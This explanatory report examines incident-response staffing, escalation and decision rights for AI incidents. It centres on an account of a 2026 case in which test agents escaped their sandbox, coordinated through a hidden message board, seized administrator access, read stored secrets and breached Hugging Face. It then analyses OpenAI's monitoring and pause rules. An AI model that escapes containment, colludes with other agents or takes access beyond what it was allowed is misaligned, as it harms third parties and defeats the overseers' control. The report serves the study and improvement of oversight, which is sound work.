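# Surge staffing and escalation rotations for fast-moving AI incidents

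## What are surge staffing and escalation rotations, and why would an AI incident need them?

Surge staffing means temporarily adding trained people when an incident exceeds what those on duty can handle. An on-call rotation is a schedule in which staff take turns being reachable and ready to respond outside normal work. It becomes an escalation rotation when it also covers the experts and managers the first responder may have to pass the problem to. Hospitals, fire services and software companies rely on such arrangements. AI companies need them for AI incidents, which are events where an AI system causes or nearly causes harm and people must respond.

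In an invented example, a company runs an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps using software tools. At 3:40 on a Sunday morning, the agent starts doing things its task doesn't call for. At 5:00 a monitoring program sends a page, an urgent automatic message that the person on call must acknowledge. The only engineer on call acknowledges it at 5:10, but she can't make sense of the logs. Only three of her colleagues know this model well enough to tell a harmless quirk from something worse. One is on a plane, one has switched off her phone, and the third answers at 6:15. By 7:00 he is sure that something is wrong. Neither he nor the engineer may order a halt, which means stopping a model's output or a computing job that runs it, because a halt would also cut off paying customers. Only a vice president can make that decision. The vice president answers the phone at 7:50,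 and the model stops a minute later.

Responders have terms for most of what happened, or should have happened, that morning. Escalation is passing an incident to people with more expertise (the colleague) or more authority (the vice president). A severity level is a grade that determines who gets called about an incident and how fast. With one in place, the engineer would not have had to work out whom to wake. A call-out is a summons to surge staff. A decision right is authority, agreed in advance, to take a particular step such as stopping a model, which the engineer lacked. If the incident had lasted into the evening, she would have needed a handover to pass it to the next shift. Later, someone would write a postmortem, an account of what happened and why.

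Larger organizations run a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches their computer systems for attacks, usually around the clock, rather than relying on one person at home overnight. They may also look for outside help. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) raises the possibility of a company calling on experts it has already vetted from government or independent bodies. Emergency services go further with mutual aid, an advance agreement between organizations to lend each other staff and equipment.

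### Where the time goes

The 251 minutes between the agent's first odd step and the halt fall into five parts.

| Part | What happens | Minutes in the example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Trouble starts, and an alert goes out | 80 | Better monitoring, more people on watch |
| Acknowledgement | A person takes on the alert | 10 | Staff awake at a desk, a second name on the list |
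| Assessment | Someone works out what is going on | 110 | The right specialist, or more reviewers if the work divides |
| Decision | Someone with authority chooses a step | 50 | A decision right held by a person on duty |
| Action | The step takes effect | 1 | Tools built beforehand |

A call-out cannot shorten the first two parts, because people call for help only after someone has noticed a problem. Only people already on duty can shorten them, and only if they follow up on what they see. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

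At the other end, action can be very quick. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure, model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. More engineers could save at most those 35 seconds. Action takes longer when it means closing thousands of accounts, or helping a hospital switch to a backup before its model is shut off. Extra people don't speed up the decision itself, and may well slow it down if each of them expects a say.

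The remaining stage is assessment, and its length depends heavily on who responds. If ten more engineers like the first were on call that Sunday, the model would still stop at about 7:51, because none of them could interpret its behavior. If the third colleague were also on call, got a page at 5:10, answered within ten minutes and needed the same 45 minutes to decide, assessment would fall from 110 minutes to 55. If he could also halt the model himself, most of the 50 minutes of decision time would be saved. The total would fall to roughly 146 minutes, more than half of it detection, without the company hiring anyone.

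### Two kinds of incident

The invented case is a loss-of-control event, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot immediately stop or correct it. The other main kind of incident is a misuse wave, a sudden rise in harmful use of a model by many people or accounts at once. The two require very different staffing rosters.

Much of the work in a misuse wave is repetitive and easy to divide among reviewers. Each reviewer opens a flagged account, reads what its owner has been doing, and blocks or clears it. If 3,000 accounts take four minutes each, that makes 200 hours of reading, which ten reviewers can finish in 20 hours and forty in five. Reviewers need training and a common set of rules, but they do not need to understand how the model works internally, so a company can keep a reserve of them.

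A few people with authority can sometimes contain an AI incident quickly with a blunt restriction, leaving most of the labor for afterwards. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a hypothetical company that raises its limit on prompts per hour and later learns from journalists that political groups are using its agents to destabilize a small country's government. The head of the SOC calls an emergency meeting, and the company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers approved in advance, such as emergency services. Finding the people responsible and building further safeguards then takes several months. Extra reviewers are most useful when the company wants to lift such a restriction without letting the misuse back in, or wants to avoid imposing it on honest users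 at all.

In a loss-of-control event, much less of the work can be shared out. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that recognizing and responding to such behavior can require several specialist teams: alignment (which works on making models act as their developers intend), safety, security, and post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training). Few people are skilled enough in any one of these areas, and fewer still know the particular model. Adding forty generalists would not help these specialists and might slow them down, because someone would have to stop and brief each newcomer.

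Such an event also needs a person with the authority to halt the model. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a growing share of a model's answers from 1 a.m. onward have nothing to do with what users asked. An automatic limit cuts off all but a short list of essential customers, but the problem continues for them. By 5 a.m., the SOC team has concluded that someone has hacked the system, but it doesn't know who or how. The chief information security officer and the chief executive are asleep. The team lead consults the playbook, decides that the risk, the scale and the unknown cause justify an emergency shutdown without further authorization, and orders it. The team later learns that the model itself caused the problem.

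So the halt came before the assessment was complete. A decision right that covers uncertain cases can save time because responders don't have to be sure before they act, but some halts will turn out to be needless. The scenario is a thought experiment, and a team lead at a real company might hesitate despite the playbook. The first signs were customer complaints, which could have meant an ordinary fault, an attack or a loss of control. Whoever grades an incident before dawn may not know which kind it is, so a company can't prepare for only one.

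### One commander and a structure that grows

Once more than a handful of people are working on an incident, someone has to direct them. The best-known method is the Incident Command System, which was developed after the California wildfires of 1970. In 13 days, 16 people died, 700 structures burned down and fire swept over half a million acres. *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a timeline from FIRESCOPE, the joint program that designed the method, records that the agencies cooperated as best they could but that communication and coordination problems hampered them. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists more specific faults. Too many people reported to one supervisor, lines of authority were unclear, agencies used different terms, and, probably worst of all, objectives were vague or missing. Congress approved money for a remedy in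 1971. Limited field tests followed in 1976, and by 1980 the main state agencies had adopted the system. It is now part of the National Incident Management System, the common framework for emergencies across the United States.

The incident commander is the one person in charge of a response while it lasts. The commander sets the objectives and priorities, decides what organization the incident needs and approves the information released to the press. A senior official grants this authority, usually in writing. *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), a guide from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, explains that the official signs a delegation of authority stating priorities and constraints, and that many agencies require this letter before a commander may take over. In the Sunday example, the vice president would have specified before the incident when the person in charge may halt the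 model. The commander may also have a deputy, who must be equally qualified and ready to step in at any time.

The organization below the commander grows with the incident. Any job that a supervisor has not delegated stays with that supervisor, so at 5:10 the lone engineer is commander, investigator, planner and press officer until she hands one of these jobs to somebody else. Each person reports to only one supervisor. FEMA's training page *NIMS Management* recommends three to seven people per supervisor, ideally no more than five, though it treats the one-to-five ratio as a guideline. At that ratio, a hundred extra reviewers need twenty team leads, and those leads need four more supervisors between them and the commander. A company that keeps reviewers in reserve but no leads will have trouble using those reviewers.

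Helpers should also wait for a request. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*, from the same training material, warns that people who turn up unasked can overburden the commander and make it harder to keep track of who is there. Something similar could easily happen at a software company, where people can join an emergency with one click on a chat channel.

Finally, the system divides the work into operational periods, which typically last 12 to 24 hours, each with its own action plan. When command changes hands, the incoming commander gets a briefing and everyone else learns who is now in charge. Wildfire agencies also limit how long people work. Under NIFC's *Safety and Risk Management* (2023), the federal fire agencies' safety standards, responders should get an hour of rest for every two hours of work or travel. A shift longer than 16 hours should be an exception that a manager justifies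 in writing. A standard assignment ends after 14 days and is followed by at least two mandatory days off.

How much of this carries over to AI is partly guesswork. Many agencies adopted the system, which is some evidence that it works, but there is no record of how many minutes it saves. Fire crews train to common standards, so one crew can relieve another, but when only three people understand a particular model, they can only relieve each other. A wave of misuse that lasts for days seems similar enough to a large fire that most of the method applies. In a loss-of-control event that ends within hours, team sizes and 12-hour periods matter little, and the useful parts are the single commander and the written authority.

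### How the idea reached AI developers

When *Deployment corrections* appeared in September 2023, public discussion of AI risk dealt mostly with testing models before release. The paper asks what a developer should do when a dangerous model is released despite that testing. O'Brien and colleagues adapt a handbook on computer security incidents from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The corrections range from blocking a single user to shutting the model down. The paper argues that developers should set up or enlarge dedicated teams for this work, modeled on the security operations center (SOC). They should also write a response plan that names the members, their duties and the decisions they can make, including who takes over when the top decision-makers are unavailable. The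 paper leaves open how to divide that authority. Its scheme also works only where the developer controls access to the model, because the developer can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

Companies have since published their own procedures, in varying detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's escalation procedure at 25%, because the text described how an internal advisory group could speed up its review but said little about what anyone would then do. OpenAI has added a good deal since the July incident, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes a section on incident response and disclosure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements, and frameworks and playbooks for incident response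 came third for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is based on opinions, and the lead author's employer sells security services to AI companies.

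## How did responders handle the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated test environment that should have kept them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives times to the minute for dozens of the models' actions, but for only a handful of the steps its own staff took. The main events are listed below in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

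| Date in 2026 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | – | An OpenAI team sees agents messaging each other and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Saturday | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Sunday | After an outage, responders find a serious compromise of an internal service |
| July 7 | Tuesday | Cybersecurity testing resumes |
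| July 11–13 | Saturday–Monday | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| July 16 | Thursday | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| July 19 | Sunday | An alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03, and responders begin stopping runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Monday | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | Tuesday | OpenAI discloses its role |
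| July 23 | Thursday | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down every workload using the main model's family |
| July 29 | Wednesday | OpenAI finds one more model from that family and shuts it down |

### Two decisions to carry on

The earliest warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, although they were supposed to work alone. The team also noticed some agents reaching the internet. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom it told.

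On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were passing messages through a shared internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps signs of an attack looked normal in a test that asks models to attack things, but the responders had found more than that. Stopping the model would have delayed some research, whereas in the invented Sunday example it meant cutting off paying customers. It is also unclear whom the on-call staff were advising, and so who made the final decision.

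The advice then remained in place for a week. OpenAI mentions no second review by anyone with more time or different training, although the following week had four working days before a public holiday on the Friday. The agents had gained administrator access to the shared service on June 26, the day before the alert, and they kept it until July 5.

That access ended when heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on July 4. At 19:50 on Sunday, July 5, responders restoring the service noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found that the agents had taken over the service with administrator privileges. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on July 6, 5 hours and 26 minutes after opening the incident. That was fast for a repair over the Independence Day weekend. Later on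 July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software.

The leaders responsible for detection and response understood only part of the problem, though. According to OpenAI, they did not know that the agents had built a message board or understand why the communication mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it in May, but this information did not reach the people who were about to judge whether testing was safe. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI concedes weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

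Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what evidence they asked for. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on July 8, still Tuesday afternoon in San Francisco.

This sequence complicates the case for fast halts. Cybersecurity testing did stop for about two days, and the mistake was restarting it. A halt on June 27 might also have led to a repair, a restart and another escape. It would have helped only if someone had used the pause to find out why the agents were talking to each other and whether they would do it again.

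### Hugging Face shut out an attacker it could not name

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The researchers are from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI says the agents went from running commands on a single worker to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

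Hugging Face has not said exactly when it noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday, July 16, says only that the company detected it earlier that week, which probably means Monday. Hugging Face released a fuller timeline on July 27. According to a summary by the IT firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI times the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday, almost 58 hours before that last action.

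Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up traces of the attack, noze reports, but the alerts were not assigned a high enough severity level, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Something similar happened at OpenAI on June 27, when people or tools noticed something and the organization rated its severity too low.

Hugging Face responded to the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Its staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed the agents from the affected machines, rebuilt those machines and replaced the stolen credentials. As a precaution, they also began replacing other credentials and advised users to replace theirs. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It thanked teams across the company for working around the clock, but did not say how many people were involved or give their job titles.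 The teams used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it still did not know which model had driven it.

A victim can often contain an attack this way without knowing who the attacker is. But Hugging Face could not stop the tests, which continued at OpenAI for six more days while agents worked their way into OpenAI's internal network.

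On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had publicly described a swarm of autonomous agents that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. OpenAI had been running large numbers of agents on a security test, and twelve days earlier its responders had caught some of them taking over an internal service. Someone who knew all of this might have suspected a connection, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Other organizations run such agents too, and the attacker could just as well have been a criminal using a model downloaded from the internet.

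### Five and a half hours on July 19

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on Sunday, July 19 (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), when a security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the same internal service. The local time was almost exactly that of the page in the invented example. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 334 minutes after the alert, while the invented company took 171 minutes to get from page to halt.

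In the meantime, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At 15:59 they took full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. If responders had acted in half the time, the first stops would have come at 14:50, seven minutes after the agents read the secrets but more than an hour before they took over the machine.

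None of this affected Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier. The harmful delay for Hugging Face was in detection. Nearly 276 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the alert on July 19, about fifty times as long as responders took after the alert to begin stopping runs. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of its own part in the breach until a week after it happened.

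The 334 minutes cover acknowledgement, assessment and decision, but OpenAI has not published times for each step. An engineer may have taken on the alert at 12:05 and spent five hours reading logs, which would be a problem of expertise or tools. Or the alert may have waited until someone in California woke up, which would be a problem of night cover. OpenAI writes that it stopped the runs shortly after investigating the initial alert. This suggests that the investigation took most of the time, but the wording is too vague to be sure.

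Early on July 20, still Sunday evening in San Francisco, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face login credentials in the files they had preserved, and contacted the company to get the credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI's responders had just traced. This exchange was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible, according to Willison (2026), who reconstructs it in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

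Each company held half of the evidence, and their responders found the link once they compared it. They might have found it three days earlier if they had exchanged technical details when the companies were in contact on July 17. But that exchange might not have revealed the link, because OpenAI had not yet found the credentials and Hugging Face has not said when it first saw the server name.

### The mobilization at OpenAI

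After establishing the scope of the activity, OpenAI mobilized what it calls a "whole-of-company response". Teams from across its departments took part and reported regularly to senior executives. They were joined by outside lawyers and technical experts retained to assist the lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) also said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee, the board-level body that oversees its safety work. In a July 29 update, OpenAI said CrowdStrike was involved in the early days of the response to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done.

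Most of this help arrived after the urgent decisions had been made. Responders had begun stopping the runs on Sunday, before anyone had linked those runs to Hugging Face. The larger group had to reconstruct two weeks of activity by hundreds of agents, rebuild damaged systems, notify other companies and find every copy of the models involved.

Finding all the running copies of the models took longest. By July 23 staff had reported all workloads using the main model's family shut down, and had locked away the weights, the files that make up a trained model. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model most responsible, along with models derived from it. On July 29, six days after the reported shutdown, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. Extra people could plausibly have helped, since several can search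 at once, but a reliable inventory of which models were running where would have helped more.

The independent researchers, Wijk and colleagues, arrived later still. They worked at OpenAI's offices from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31 and returned twice in August, spending six days on site in total. They thanked employees for finding time to answer questions during an unusually busy period. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models and moved staff onto security, safety and alignment, which it says significantly set back its research. This was a kind of surge staffing, but it moved existing employees off other projects.

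### Why did so much happen at weekends?

The three alerts came on Saturday, June 27, Sunday, July 5, and Sunday, July 19. If alerts were equally likely on any day of the week, all three would fall on a weekend about 2% of the time. The attack on Hugging Face was also concentrated on a weekend. According to noze's daily counts, agents carried out about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, two thirds of them on the Saturday and Sunday.

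The record partly supports the conclusion that too few people were watching, and that those who were watching hesitated to disturb anyone else. Hugging Face's list of improvements after the attack included alerting that pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend paging had not worked well. The speed of the attack also matters, because agents that can gain control of several groups of machines in 13 hours can start on a Saturday and finish before a team returns to work on Monday morning.

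Still, the 2% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the three alerts were not independent. All of them concerned the same test and the same internal service, and the July 5 alert followed from an outage that the agents had caused the night before. OpenAI also made serious mistakes on weekdays. Nobody revisited the June 27 advice during the following working week, and testing resumed on a Tuesday.

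OpenAI's launch schedule can explain the Saturday peak. Wijk and colleagues found that many more agents joined the message board as OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11, so activity would have risen then whatever Hugging Face's staff were doing. The weekend may still have mattered in another way, because when researchers start a long run on a Friday, the agents do much of their work while the fewest people are at their desks. No one outside OpenAI knows whether the timing was habit or chance.

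We would need a comparison to show that weekends slowed the response, such as how long OpenAI took to act on similar alerts that came on weekdays. OpenAI has not published one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. We would learn more from detailed timelines of how the two companies' staff responded than from further study of these three dates.

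### Too few people, the wrong expertise or unclear authority?

OpenAI's delays could have come from a shortage of responders, a lack of the right specialists, or uncertainty about who could order a halt. Each cause would call for a different remedy, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A staff shortage explains little about how responders handled the first two alerts. There were enough people on June 27 to trace the activity to its source, and enough on July 5 to find the compromise and rebuild the service within six hours. Five more engineers with the same training would probably have reached the same conclusions, perhaps a little sooner. A shortage could have mattered more on July 19, when the alert came before dawn on a Sunday. It could easily have waited for someone to respond, or reached one person when the work needed several. OpenAI has published nothing that confirms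 this or rules it out.

A lack of the right expertise is a better explanation. Both times, responders got the security facts largely right but missed what those facts meant about the models. On July 5 they treated the agents much like any intruder, blocking the way in and changing the locks. A specialist in model behavior might have asked why agents built to work separately were cooperating, and whether they would look for another way to do so after a restart. OpenAI also leans toward this view, writing that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

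It is not clear that putting an alignment researcher on the on-call rotation would have helped much. OpenAI has not said what training the on-call staff had or whom they consulted. The natural people to ask on June 27 were the researchers running the test, and if they said that all was well, the experts were present and were wrong. Some employees also already knew about the message board, and an alignment researcher on call on July 5 would not have been much help if nobody had told them about May and June. A written handover, or one list of open concerns that every responder had to read, might have done more and taken very little effort.

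The evidence that authority was unclear is mostly indirect. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear. But on July 5 responders took offline a service that many research workloads relied on, with no recorded dispute over permission. There is also no sign that anyone wanted a halt on June 27 and could not get one. If authority was the problem, it probably mattered most at the restart, for which OpenAI identifies no decision-maker.

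It is also possible that the right people were on call, knew they could stop the run, and thought it was not worth stopping. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had written to senior executives months earlier, worried that no one was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and added no new security measures. The newspaper had seen messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and their warning concerned monitoring rather than on-call decisions. The report does not show that anyone pressured the staff who gave the advice on June 27, but it suggests that stopping a test might have been unwelcome inside the company because it could delay a release, even with no customers affected.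 If that made responders reluctant to stop the run, better rosters would have changed little, and OpenAI's later rule that responders should pause when in doubt addresses the problem more directly.

The record points most strongly to missing expertise and lost information for June 27 and July 5, and is inconclusive about July 19. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in a post published the same day. It did not specify which signals it meant or who should have acted on them.

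### What OpenAI has not published

Most of what the technical report leaves out concerns the responders. OpenAI does not state how many people responded on any date, how many were on call, where they were, or whether anyone was called in from home. It also does not give the severity level of any of the three alerts or explain how the June 27 advice was recorded and passed on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the document contains no reasoning by OpenAI employees, which is the most important omission for understanding staffing and escalation. For example, the report describes what an agent was doing at 15:59 on July 19, but not what the person investigating it believed then or whom that person had tried to reach.

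The independent study does not fill the gap. Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but their remit excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, a period that included none of the three alerts. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find those limits more frightening than the details of the attack.

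More information about the response may become public. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the processes and working practices behind it. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company that month, and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. On-call schedules, paging logs and chat messages from those three weekends would resolve most of the staffing questions that the technical report leaves open.

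## Who is paged at an AI company, and who may stop a model?

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents misuse an internal service and advised that the test continue. Two months later, the company described a rule that makes stopping the default response to its most serious alerts. OpenAI has published more about how fast responders should act than about who they are or who makes the final decision.

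### From alert to halt

The procedure begins with automated monitors that look for dangerous or forbidden behavior by a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something concerning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.

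Anyone who receives that page may end the experiment at once. If responders let it run while they investigate, a second limit of 30 minutes starts when the page is sent, not when someone acknowledges it. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish by then that the alert is a false positive.

Stopping a job at OpenAI now takes less than a minute. Control Room, the central system that OpenAI described in November 2026, marks the job as stopped and refuses the job's next request for model output. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, the delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a layer that briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI hopes to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers stop by default. It covers all of the company's frontier research jobs, and OpenAI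 is extending it to other research.

If OpenAI meets both of its 30-minute limits, the halt should come within about an hour of the monitors' first finding. In the invented Sunday example, the page went out at 5:00 and the model stopped at 7:51. Under OpenAI's rule it would have stopped just after 5:30, because the engineer would not have had to understand the logs, find the right colleague or wake the vice president. The rule would have saved 140 minutes of assessment and decision, but it would not have shortened the 80 minutes before the page.

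These limits are a target and an expectation, and OpenAI wrote that responders are "expected" to pause, not that they must. The rule also depends on someone answering a page within the 30 minutes, and OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody does.

OpenAI limits the monitoring requirement to evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. But after concluding on August 7 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The requirement would have covered the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI's public services run on a different, more centralized system, with separate arrangements for taking a model down.

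OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident for weeks, and an unfamiliar incident is harder to catch. A page would also have helped only if the people who received it had decided to stop the run, and on June 27 they had decided to let it continue.

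### Who has to prove what?

In an ordinary on-call rotation, an engineer needs a reason to shut something down. Under the 30-minute rule, the people who want to keep the model running must show that it is safe, and the model stops if the evidence is inconclusive.

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *H* the harm from leaving a real problem running, and *C* the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost time, and leaving a real problem running would cost $10 million. The threshold is then 1%. Responders who are 90% sure that the alert is false should still pause, because a 10% chance that it is real is ten times the threshold.

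If the halt would instead cut off paying customers and cost $2 million, the threshold rises to 20%. Responders who still see a 10% chance of harm should then let the model run while they keep investigating. So a rule that is sensible for research may be too strict for a public service. The arithmetic assumes that a pause would prevent all of the harm and that responders can estimate its probability. They probably can't do that well at five in the morning, and one advantage of a fixed rule is that it doesn't require an estimate.

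Whether the rule would have required a pause on June 27 depends on what counts as a false positive. That day's alert was accurate, since agents really were probing the network. If a false positive is an alert about something that did not happen, the rule would have required a pause. But if it also includes real activity that responders consider harmless, the on-call staff could have cleared the alert within half an hour, reasoning that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, and given the same advice. The word "conclusively" favors the stricter reading, but OpenAI's August documents do not define "false positive", and defining it would matter far more than cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

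OpenAI also does not state whether one person can clear an alert alone. Three teams receive the page, and OpenAI writes as if they reach one conclusion together. If the security engineer is satisfied and the researcher isn't, the natural reading is that they have established nothing conclusively and should pause. Requiring two people from different teams to agree before a run continues would give some protection against one person's bad judgment, but it would cause more pauses on nights when only one of them answers.

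The rule could pause many harmless runs if false alarms are common. Suppose there are two top-priority alerts a week, nine in ten of them are false, and responders clear half of the false ones in time. They would pause about 47 harmless runs a year, almost one a week. Researchers would complain, and responders might start clearing alerts too readily. The August documents don't give the number of alerts, false alarms or pauses, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has this problem.

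### The four changes of August 2026

The 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts. For everything else, OpenAI announced that it was adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, had already summarized that plan. The table compares the new protocol's four parts with the framework's section on incidents.

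| Change | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Not specified in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Defines which behaviors require escalation, and the response at each level | Procedures for determining severity | The levels, and deadlines for all but the most severe alerts |
| Escalation protocol | Covers both automated alerts and concerns that employees raise | Lists employee reports among the ways to detect an incident | Whom an employee tells, and how soon that person must reply |
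| Named teams | Identifies more precisely which teams must take part | Procedures for notifying "appropriate internal teams" | How many people, and which specialists are available at night |
| Decision rights | Covers pausing, isolating systems, notifying others and approving a restart | Response teams act "if necessary" | Who holds each right, and who stands in for them |

OpenAI had much of this in outline before the incident. In May, it had procedures for grading incidents and notifying teams, and it listed employees' reports as a way of detecting incidents. Even so, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not heard about the agents' message board. A notification procedure can fail, especially if it leaves staff to work out whom to tell.

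Two of the August changes are substantial. The first is the set of severity triggers, which includes unauthorized coordination between agents. The on-call staff found such coordination on June 27, and with this trigger they would have had to escalate the case whatever they thought of it. The second is the list of decision rights, since the May section on incidents did not assign the power to stop or restart anything.

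Approving a restart may be the most important right on that list, given what followed the July 7 restart. OpenAI was more careful after it learned of the Hugging Face breach. It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before resuming it. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. In its account, OpenAI does not say who made those decisions or what a research team could do if it disagreed.

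OpenAI listed all four items under the heading "Changes made" but described most of them in the future tense, so in August they were closer to a plan than a working system. The advisers interviewed for *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from the security research firm IANS, thought the technical report also left open which standards and governance structures the whole industry should adopt.

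### What have other companies disclosed?

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, compared eight AI companies using their public documents and their answers to a survey. Microsoft was not among the eight. In the table, OpenAI's published measures are from 2026, and everything else is from the 2025 comparison.

| Company | Published | Told the survey |
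|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts, a pause after 30 minutes of doubt, a halt within 35 seconds | On-call rotations across functions, response leads, escalation thresholds, worldwide rollback of models |
| Z.ai | No incident staffing listed | A named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, a live drill, worldwide rollback within 12 hours |
| Anthropic | Reports on misuse, and a promise to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protection | No incident staffing listed |
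| Google DeepMind | A report on misuse, and an aim to inform authorities of serious unmitigated risks | No incident staffing listed |
| Meta | Reports on abuse of its platforms, but none on frontier models | No incident staffing listed |
| xAI | A general aim of openness about its risk policies | No incident staffing listed |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | No incident staffing listed, though Chinese rules require them to report illegal content | No incident staffing listed |

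A gap in the table is weak evidence that a company has nobody on call. The institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none for OpenAI either, even though OpenAI said in the same survey that it had on-call rotations. OpenAI has since published the procedures described above. The other companies may have done something similar in 2026, so their rows show only what was public in 2025.

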